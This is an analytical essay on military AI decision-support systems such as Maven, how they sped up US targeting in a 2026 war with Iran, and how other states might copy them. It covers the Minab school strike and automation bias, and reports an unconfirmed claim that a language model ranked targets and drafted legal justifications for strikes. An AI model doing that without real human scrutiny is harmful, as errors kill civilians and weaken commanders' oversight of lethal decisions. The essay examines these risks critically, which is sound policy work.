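# How military AI decision-support systems spread between states after a war or crisis, and whether their spread can be reversed or governed

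## What military decision-support systems do

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets, priorities or courses of action to the people who make the decisions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces armed forces' use of such software back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand. Such a program might calculate how far an aircraft can fly from its speed and fuel, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data. For example, a system might learn what a tank looks like from above by analysing images of tanks.

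The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Other governments could see American forces use it in the 2026 war with Iran, and some already have their own systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of the practices that make it usable, by any route, including purchase, copying and transfer between allies. Proliferation is diffusion that someone regards as a security problem and wants to limit. Governments can therefore disagree about which word applies. Moscow may well see proliferation when a NATO member adopts Maven, even though Washington sees that member as a partner.

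### From drone video to targeting

Project Maven began in 2017 to address a narrow problem: American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress by Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes this backlog and says analysts often spent sixteen-hour days searching the video for small anomalies. The project's founding director, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had already helped bring Palantir's data software to Afghanistan in 2011. Lawfare reports that the software, by combining records there, showed that American forces had raided a single location at least 20 times.

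Google supplied early technology for Maven and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took its place, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The name "Maven" still covers the whole programme, including the image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users view the models' detections and act on them.

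The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment formation, began using the platform for targeting. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose and struck targets. Probasco (2024) suggests in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the achievement was more organisational than technical. At least 21 companies took part. Engineers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to regular military exercises, and soldiers told them what had failed.

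Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations by region or function) held Maven licences by early 2026. An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened the system to the entire Marine Corps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Palantir claims that the number of users doubles every six months, which CSIS calculates would mean roughly 80,000 people. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that there were more than 50,000.

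### One targeting cycle

A targeting cycle is the sequence of finding, identifying, prioritising, approving, striking and assessing a target. The target might be, for example, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that a drone passes over.

The launcher first has to appear in data that an analyst will look at. Before Maven, radar returns, intercepted signals, satellite images and written reports reached analysts through separate systems, some of them as printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven therefore starts with data fusion, combining streams in incompatible formats on one map that also shows the positions of friendly forces. Aalok Mehta of CSIS describes it as "essentially an overlay" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The version at Central Command, which runs American operations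 in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited by CSIS. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Next, computer-vision models, which learn from images to recognise kinds of objects, scan the video and put a yellow box around the launcher. A person then confirms or rejects the label. The models' performance depends on conditions. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne's exercises noticed one model getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Once an analyst accepts the detection, it becomes an item in a workflow. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which Stanley did this with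 a few mouse clicks.

Our launcher is now one candidate target among others. The staff remove any that are not lawful and valid targets and rank the rest by priority. Software of this type can show an artillery officer the likely threats and a suggested order of engagement, but public accounts give little detail on how Maven does this. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks weapons for a given strike but mentions no equivalent for ranking targets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the target ranking comes from the software and how much from the staff.

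How Maven matches weapons to targets is clearer. It lists the aircraft, artillery or other units that could hit the launcher, ranks them, and lets the user compare their time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, and the request goes up the chain of command to someone who can approve or refuse it. After approval, Maven sends the target data and fire order directly to the Army's artillery control software, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Users then watch the result on drone or satellite feeds and store the damage assessment in the same system. If the launcher survived, it can go back on the target list.

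It is harder to establish how much faster these systems make an army. Probasco found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match the performance of an American targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This result comes from exercises, which built up from simulations to live rounds against practice targets, and it concerns tempo and staffing, so it cannot show how often the same cell would pick the wrong building in a real war. Stanley also claims that Maven cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. These figures presumably cover different parts of the process, but Stanley defines neither, and neither measures the time a person spends on approval. CSIS maintains that targeting can become faster without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement,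 but it offers no error rates to support this.

### What a language model adds

Image-recognition software only detects whether a given kind of object is in a picture, and where. A large language model, which learns from web text, books and computer code, can work with documents and take questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, told Manson that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. He said they can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns across time. In the case of the launcher, the vision model marks it on today's video. An analyst could then ask the language model where similar launchers have appeared over the past month, which intelligence reports mention them, and what the commander might do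 about this one.

Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes tools for asking questions about uploaded documents, building specialised assistants, and handling the rules on which intelligence may be shared with allies. Terrill reports that defence officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The evidence on what language models contribute in combat is weaker. An anonymous official told Manson that they bring a fivefold increase in targeting speed on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision, and CSIS repeats the figures without giving a method. A 2023 Palantir demonstration provides one of the fuller public pictures of the workflow, but it showed features the company was then still planning.

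The model behind these tools can also change. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to power them on classified networks. In 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Language models also change what a reviewer has to check. A person can see the mistake in an image when a vision model puts its yellow box around a school bus. But a reviewer would have to read all forty reports to notice that a language model's summary of them left out a crucial sentence.

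### Targets, plans, and war and peace

Picking targets is the best documented use of decision support. Probasco's team spent months interviewing soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises. The Pentagon has also shown the software in public. Even so, much of the information comes from the officials who run the system and the company that sells it. One former senior defence official called Stanley's video an "extended Palantir commercial" and told DefenseScoop that it left out much of what the platform does. The official also complained that viewers would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war.

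The next level up is planning operations, which means deciding what whole forces will do over the coming days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give two American examples. The first is the air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours. Planners match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers, and they repeat the process when these do not fit together. Much of the coordination on targets is done in Excel and PowerPoint. A commander who wants a couple of dozen known targets moved up the list may wait three or four days, a delay that repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks in Iraq in 2003. Scheduling software like that used by parcel-delivery firms could shorten the allocation of aircraft. The second example is ammunition resupply. A system with data on the planned targets and each unit's stocks could keep a draft resupply order always ready for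 a commander to review.

Both are proposals. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the tools they propose do not exist, although parts may be in development, and that the main obstacle is that the data is kept in individual units' spreadsheets. However, the Marines already file their situation reports through a Maven application, and Stanley mentions a supply-planning tool at Indo-Pacific Command. Decision support at this level is therefore in use, but only in some places, and the public evidence does not yet include anything like the 20-person targeting cell.

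There is little public evidence that military decision-support systems advise political leaders on whether to strike first, how to answer an attack, or when to stop fighting. Stanley writes that Maven gives a shared view to decision-makers from the forward-deployed operator up to the President. Seeing the same map as a field headquarters may well change a president's decisions, but Stanley describes no function that recommends going to war or making peace. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) includes early warning, simulation and the analysis of courses of action among strategic applications, but it surveys what militaries plan as well as what they have.

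The most serious decisions at this level fall under nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and systems that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and give the order. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, is one of the combatant commands with Maven licences, but this does not show that Maven has any part in nuclear decisions. When DefenseScoop asked the commands how they used Maven, Strategic Command referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security. Software could affect nuclear decisions without controlling any missiles, since leaders might have only minutes to question a false warning of attack.

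### The line between advice and an autonomous weapon

A military decision-support system makes a recommendation to a person, who decides what to do, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Nadibaidze and colleagues complain that international debate has concentrated on autonomy in weapons, at the end of the targeting process, and has overlooked software that may have more influence earlier in the process.

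The distinction does not depend on how advanced the AI is. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s used far simpler software than Maven's, yet could engage incoming missiles automatically once their operators had switched that mode on. Maven uses modern machine learning at several steps but does not proceed without a human. Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should name the exact kind of system they mean, because an objection to one does not always apply to another. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it.

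In use, though, the human role can shrink to a tap on a screen. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, that users can automate Palantir's platform to the point where a person approves the target and the software connects everything else from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot needed only to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system adapts to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. On that description, the size of the human role depends largely on how a military configures the system and what orders it gives.

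Speed reduces the human role further. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope units with Maven will one day make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work evenly and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer can study an image and a recommendation in that time, but can hardly read the intelligence behind them or wait for a drone to make another pass.

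Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, is also likely to do most harm when reviews are short. The problem is familiar from studies of pilots and their autopilots. Wood and colleagues mention it as a common objection to military decision support, alongside a bias towards acting when waiting would be wiser. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when the software may weaken it.

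Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if this is true of every strike, it doesn't tell us how much judgement went into each one. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds has the same formal authority as one who examines the evidence and rejects one in ten. To tell them apart, an investigator would need records of how long each review took and how often each officer rejected a recommendation.

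## What other states can learn from a war fought with these systems

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon calls its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. Foreign governments watched the campaign closely, and it may well have a large demonstration effect, a change in other states' beliefs and plans after they see a technology used in war. The lessons they should draw depend on how much of the campaign's speed came from AI and what that speed achieved.

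### The strike count and who credits AI for it

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the attacks that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, while the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites Central Command for more than 13,000 after thirty-eight days. These totals give an average of about 340 to 430 targets a day.

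On 11 March, when the count stood at 5,500, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited AI and said its tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. He did not name any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Journalists have since named Maven and Anthropic's Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes software that generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. It also says that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. This last claim needs confirmation, because CSIS's account of the platform mentions no such ranking.

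Officials who worked on an internal Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, says AI got aircrews warnings of Iranian threats in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes.

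All of these people describe how long one step took, but none estimates how many targets the same forces would have hit with older software, which a foreign general staff would need to know. Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, write only that news stories and Central Command's statements "suggest" that AI tools helped make the tempo possible.

### Twenty people and two thousand

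The best-known figure in favour of military AI, that a 20-person Maven cell did work that took 2,000 people in 2003, predates the war. It is based on the 18th Airborne Corps's performance in 2022, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory analysed in 2024.

The finding concerns artillery and missiles fired by the Army. Aircraft strikes go through the slower air tasking cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call significantly more complex. The campaign against Iran relied heavily on aircraft and cruise missiles, so the finding does not show that it needed only a hundredth of the usual staff.

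The two cells are also 19 years apart. In that time armies acquired better networks, more drones and shared digital maps, and the comparison does not separate their effects from those of machine learning. The 20 people also depend on analysts elsewhere who interpret images and keep records of what stands at each location. A government that read about the 20-person cell and cut those analysts would be removing people the cell needs.

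Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. If that rate held in an operation, people would have to catch about four wrong labels in every ten, and a small, fast cell has less time to check each one.

### What the tempo achieved

The campaign did reduce Iran's ability to shoot back. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that by 10 March Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Cooper later told the Senate that his forces had met their military objectives in less than 40 days. According to the Defense Department, he pointed above all to Iran's reduced ability to project power beyond its borders.

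The opening strikes did not prevent retaliation. An Army report describes the first hours of Iran's response as the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. On 1 March, an undetected drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

The political results look much worse. Turse (2026) concluded in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. The two sides reached a ceasefire that month, but Trump declared it over on 10 July, according to The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026). Also in July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". In late November, Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American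 forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

The war had not ended by early December. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December quotes Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, as saying the strait would stay closed until the other side met seven conditions. The White House says the shipping lanes are open. The ship-tracking firm Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in and around the strait between 1 and 27 November. The oil price was more than 30 percent above its pre-war level. Trump argues that the American naval blockade is hurting Iran enough that he needs neither a deal nor more bombing.

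Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argues that targeting software is good at producing many potential targets but does not assess whether hitting more of them will win the war. After Trump said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target", the target count more than doubled, but Iran still did not accept American terms.

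Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, places the war in a longer series of failures by strategic air power, this time assisted by AI. That reading seems better than Newsweek's headline about betrayal by AI. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed, so the outcome is poor evidence that targeting software fails at targeting. It more strongly suggests that faster targeting was not enough to make Iran give in, although a slower campaign might have left Iran with more missiles.

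### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November, so much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN.

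The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show a barrier between the school and the compound by 2016, and a soccer pitch and painted play markings by 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but noted them in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database entry. Staff entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

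The military had later chances to catch the mistake. According to SAN's summary of CNN's reporting, sources said that the targeting databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, which two of the sources put down to "expediency". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site.

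Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and assumed that it would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they assumed this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If the company is right, this was an unusual case of automation bias, because the staff trusted Maven to make a check it was not meant to make. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since built functions that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version could not do this, or could not do it well.

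The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the public evidence does not show that an AI system chose the school on its own. The evidence also does not show that a vision model mistook the school for a naval building, or that Maven gave the site a higher priority than the staff would have.

Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the stale data. The error did begin there, but that doesn't explain why nobody stopped it. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, planners had little time to finalise targets, and software that produces a list in minutes makes such a schedule easier to accept. However, the people who reviewed the building after 2019 had years to correct the record and didn't. Extra hours in February would have helped only if someone had used them to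 look at a recent picture of the building.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. He said that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. He thinks checking a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it.

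A United Nations fact-finding mission was harsher, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding, which is not binding, covers Minab and a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people.

CNN reported in September on a later case at sea, in which AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe wrongly that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The error became clear only after American forces had moved to make the ship submit to inspection. One source said the incident nearly started a war, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article.

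### Why strike counts are weak evidence

To hit 1,000 targets in a day, an air force needs 1,000 known locations, enough weapons to hit them, aircraft or launchers within range, and enemy defences weak enough for the weapons to get through. Software can shorten the work of connecting these but cannot replace any of them. The United States had all four. About 50,000 of its service members were in and around the Middle East, Israel was attacking at the same time, and the two countries had already fought Iran in June 2025.

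The target list may matter most on the first day. Planners had prepared the opening strikes in advance, so the first-day total, the most famous number of the war, partly reflects years of earlier intelligence work. After that day, the average fell to between about 320 and 410 targets a day, depending on which date one accepts for the 13,000th target. Some of the fall must also have come from a shortage of good targets and the strain on crews and aircraft. The Pentagon's main targeting database dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its contents by hand. The entry for Minab was already years old when the war started.

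An example with invented numbers shows how far such a count should move a careful observer. Suppose that a defence ministry begins with a probability of 0.3 that AI gives an armed force a large advantage. It puts the chance of seeing such a fast campaign at 0.8 if AI does give that advantage. If AI does not, the ministry puts the chance at 0.5, because the United States might well have struck this fast anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

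(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41

The ministry should take AI more seriously than before but still think it more likely than not that AI gives no large advantage. This result depends heavily on the 0.5 chance it gave to a military fighting at this pace without AI. A ministry that believed almost nobody could do so, and put that chance at 0.1, would see the same war and put the probability of a large advantage at about 0.77.

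The ministry could also easily count the same evidence twice. The same forces produced both the 1,000 targets on the first day and the 13,000 in the first weeks, using the same software and partly the same lists, so the second number adds little evidence. If the ministry treated the two numbers as independent observations and applied the same chances each time, it would reach 0.52.

News of the stalemate should then lower the estimate. Suppose the ministry thinks a war this one-sided has a 0.5 probability of lasting nine months if AI gives a large advantage and a 0.7 probability if it does not. Its estimate falls from 0.41 to about 0.33, close to where it began. Lowering the estimate makes sense only if "advantage" means winning wars. The continued danger in the Strait of Hormuz gives a ministry less reason to revise its view if it cares about finding and hitting targets quickly.

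### The Gulf War and Gaza

Governments have drawn lessons from an American air campaign before. In 1991 a US-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days, then drove them out of Kuwait in a ground offensive that lasted about 100 hours. Iraq had a large army with mostly Soviet equipment, so its defeat alarmed Beijing and Moscow.

After the Gulf War, China changed its military strategy. In 1993 its leaders instructed the People's Liberation Army to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions, and they spent the following decades buying and building the sensors, missiles and communications that this required. Soviet officers had written in the 1980s about joining sensors and precision weapons into a single system that could find and destroy targets quickly, and in Moscow the war seemed to confirm their theory. But the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, and Russia could not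 afford to build such a force for many years.

Their reading was broadly right about where warfare was going but less reliable about why the coalition had won. Guided weapons, which dominated the television coverage, made up less than a tenth of the bombs the coalition dropped. The coalition also had more than five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia without serious interference, and it fought in open desert. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The war helps justify the 0.5 in the example above, because the coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties in about six weeks without today's machine learning.

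The war in Gaza is the closer technological precedent. Israel has used AI-assisted systems there to combine intelligence and recommend targets. The Gospel recommends buildings and other sites, while Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants. In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. He cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

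The war in Gaza shows that such software can keep an air force supplied with targets for months, but it is much weaker evidence of what the software could do against a capable state. Hamas had no air force and almost no air defence, and Israel had spent years collecting data on a small territory next to its own. Even with these advantages, two years of bombardment did not destroy Hamas, which agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025. A government that wanted the Gospel to supply targets for months in a war against a large, distant country would first need comparable surveillance of that country.

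### Copying the part that shows

A government that wants to imitate the Iran campaign can start by buying software, and the campaign's strike count encourages it to do so. The conditions that made so many strikes possible, such as a large supply of missiles, take longer to acquire and get less publicity. If a state with 200 long-range missiles used a system that recommended 1,000 targets a day, it would run out of missiles on the first day with at least 800 targets left. The system might still help it choose the best 200 targets, but the quality of the ranking would then matter far more than the speed.

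The need for up-to-date records is even easier to overlook. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand old target entries, and the most important ones took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Even the United States, with one of the world's largest intelligence services, listed an elementary school as a naval facility. A poorer state that buys the software without the analysts will probably have more errors like that one, and will strike the misidentified sites faster.

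Other states are more likely to draw a bad lesson because the successes were made public first. Central Command published them within days, while the account of the 2019 remark leaked to the press in June and the fuller story of the staff's reliance on Maven leaked in September. A ministry that made its plans in March would have seen the tempo but little of what went wrong. One that waited could learn more useful lessons, such as connecting its databases before speeding up its targeting, or making the software check the age of each record. Lewis doubts that many will ask for such features. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely request tools for preventing civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

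Some foreign commentators have drawn the opposite lesson from Cooper's. *Что пошло не так с разработанным ИИ планом войны в Иране*, a commentary published by the Russian defence news site VPK.name in the second month of the war, blames AI for the whole plan. Its theory is that the software had absorbed years of Western media coverage portraying the Iranian regime as hated and backward, and so predicted that the state would collapse once its leaders were dead. The commentary provides no evidence that AI designed the campaign, and the public record describes AI helping with targets, not forecasting a revolution. But even a Russian officer who believed the theory might conclude that Russia should train its own systems on its own data, rather than reject military AI.

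## How a state obtains a system and makes it work

A government that wants its own version of Maven needs at least eight things. It needs an AI model, computers to run it, sensors such as drones and radars, and labelled data (images and records that people have marked with the correct answer). It also needs secure networks, integration software that brings everything onto one screen, trained staff, and doctrine (an armed force's agreed way of working and fighting). A state can get some of these from abroad within hours, but others take years to build at home.

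| Component | Usual routes | Rough time until it works |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Download, subscription, licence, theft | Days to weeks |
| Computing hardware | Purchase, rented cloud computing, grey market | Weeks if rented, years for a large data centre |
| Sensors | Purchase, commercial satellite images, allied intelligence | Days for bought images, years for the state's own satellites |
| Labelled data | Domestic work, some sharing between allies | Years, with constant updating |
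| Secure networks | Purchase, domestic construction | Years |
| Integration software | Purchase, transfer from an ally, domestic development | Months to install, years to connect every old database |
| Trained staff | Domestic training, allied instructors | Months for operators, years for experienced officers |
| Doctrine | Foreign manuals, exercises, war | Years |

These times are estimates for a state that already has functioning armed forces and money to spend. The 18th Airborne Corps, which had American budgets and software engineers, took about two years to get from a disappointing first test to a system it relied on.

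### Buying, borrowing and building

The quickest way to get integration software is to buy a finished platform, because the supplier has already done most of the engineering. Models used to be harder for small states to obtain. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) explains that building one takes skilled people, computing power and good data, and that export controls on advanced chips make it harder still. Google, Meta and OpenAI have since dropped their bans on military use of their models, so a small state can now license a closed model instead of building its own, although the supplier may later change the terms.

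Commercial subscriptions can make up for missing sensors. According to Mishra and colleagues, Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped it strike Russian positions at long range during the liberation of Kherson. A state without satellites can get pictures of an enemy's bases quickly if a company will sell them. It would still need drones or aircraft to follow anything that moves between satellite passes.

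An ally that transfers a system usually provides training too, but the transfer can take much longer than the announcement suggests. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine then needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and had crashes linked to pilot error in that time, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. A software platform should arrive much sooner than a jet, since it needs no runways or spare engines. But the recipient's staff still have to learn to use it, and the ally has to decide how much of its own intelligence they may see.

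States obtain some hardware unofficially. Steckler notes that Russian and Ukrainian drones have both carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, small computers that run AI on the drone itself, and that Russia gets them through grey-market suppliers.

Labelled data is probably the hardest part to buy. A state needs pictures of its enemies' equipment in the terrain and weather where it expects to fight, and somebody has to label them. This is difficult even for the United States. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, the US Army's programme for supplying its units with AI, said the data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. The US Navy was capturing only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced.

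### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight model is one that anyone can run on suitable hardware after downloading its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI calculation found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

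The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with downloadable weights on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so an estimate of any single model's lag could easily be wrong by months.

The lag depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with photos of half-built IKEA furniture, which is perhaps a little closer to reading drone images than a mathematics exam is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a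 factor of two. Epoch's average lag of four months would become nearly eight if the same correction applied to it, which is uncertain.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the distance to the best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. However, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model of the time scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60.

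These lags are still short, which makes theft less attractive. A spy who copied a trained model's file would have a working model, not just instructions for building one. But on Epoch's average, a state that stole the best closed model would be only about four months ahead of a rival that downloaded the best open-weight one for free.

A state that is four months behind in models can still be many years behind in military capability, partly because Epoch's figure covers only some of the AI involved. Steckler points out that Maven has mainly used computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI than the general-purpose models Epoch ranks. A state that lacks labelled pictures of its enemy's rocket launchers can't make up for them by downloading a better language model.

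A better model also helps most where the rest of the system already works. Steckler cites an intelligence official as saying that the number of targets processed a day rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with Claude. This is probably the same claim that Manson reported. Even if the figures are right, Claude produced the second increase on a platform that had already been in development for years. A state that downloaded a comparable model would not get the data feeds, the map or the approval workflow.

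### Two states with the same model

Suppose two states, A and B, download the same model on the same day. They have the same drones and missiles, and each faces an enemy with 100 truck-mounted rocket launchers. In State A, drones, radars and headquarters share a network, and trained staff keep the target records current. In State B, each drone unit stores video on its own computers, and somebody has to copy and convert the files before the model can read them. The numbers here are invented.

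State A needs 30 minutes between a drone's pass and a missile's impact. Sending the video takes 1 minute, the model takes 1, checking and approval take 13, and the missile flies for 15. State B needs 150 minutes. The model and the missile take as long as in State A, but sending the video takes 90 minutes. Checking and approval take 44 because officers have to phone other headquarters and retype coordinates.

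If a launcher stays in one place for an hour on average, and is equally likely to leave at any moment, the share of launchers still there after t minutes is e^(−t/60). This gives:

State A: e^(−30/60) ≈ 0.61

State B: e^(−150/60) ≈ 0.08

If the drones find all 100 launchers and every missile lands where its crew aims it, State A destroys 61 launchers and State B destroys 8.

The model also mistakes 25 buildings for launchers in each state. State A's staff compare these with radar data and recent records, and reject 20 of them. State B's staff reject only 5. Because buildings don't move, State B hits all 20 that remain. Altogether, State A fires 105 missiles, or about 1.7 for each launcher it destroys, while State B fires 120, or 15 for each launcher. An observer who counted only strikes would conclude that State B had the better system.

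Suppose State B gets a newer model that mistakes only 10 buildings for launchers. If its staff still catch one mistake in five, it wrongly strikes 8 buildings instead of 20, but it still destroys only 8 launchers. If it instead kept the old model and connected its drones to a network, cutting the 90 minutes to 1, it would destroy 36 launchers.

State A has the advantage against moving targets. State B's delay of two and a half hours would matter much less against bridges and airfields, which stay in place, so the model might be useful to State B almost at once. State B's out-of-date records would still cause trouble.

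### Adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, would say that State B lacks adoption capacity, the ability to pay for a military innovation and reorganise its forces around it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) distinguishes two requirements. Financial intensity is how much money a state needs to buy or build the technology. Organisational capital is what its armed forces need in order to change their recruiting, training and operations to suit it.

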